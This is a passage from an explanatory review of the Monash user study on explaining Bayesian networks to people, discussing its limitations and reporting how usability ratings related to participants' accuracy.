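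With only three questions, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. But the benefit was significantly smaller than for ordinary path questions, so too little data does not fully explain the lack of improvement. Nyberg and colleagues attribute it to the short training. People may also have learned to read the display without learning how the network reasons. In that case, more training with the display might not help, and they would need practice at predicting the effect of new findings.

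Ordinary software lets people enter a finding and watch the probabilities change, but Nyberg and colleagues removed this function from all the versions, so the group without explanations had less to work with than a real user would. With it, someone could have answered the question about the ice cream in seconds. The experiment therefore shows that explanations are better than a static picture of a network, but not how much they would add to a network that people can try out.

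The researchers also wrote the explanations and made the animations by hand, using templates they had not yet finished turning into software. A program may produce worse text, as the missing X-ray in Sevilla and colleagues' example shows. The design suits only small networks, so the results may not apply to larger ones like ALARM. They may also not apply to experts. A doctor knows which findings to expect together and might need less help with the ice cream question, or might be more likely to reject an explanation that contradicts experience.

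At the end, participants rated the system's usability from 0 to 100. The average was 57 to 60 among those with explanations and 50 among those without. People who had answered more questions correctly tended to rate the system higher, although they had not been told their marks. The correlation was 0.41, so marks account for only about 17 per cent of the variation in ratings. A designer who chose explanations by their ratings would do better than chance, but would still often mistake a system that people like for one that they understand. Butz and colleagues' participants most often chose the plain network as the most insightful format, but in the Monash experiment, people who had only the plain network gave the fewest correct answers to questions about findings, common effects and paths.
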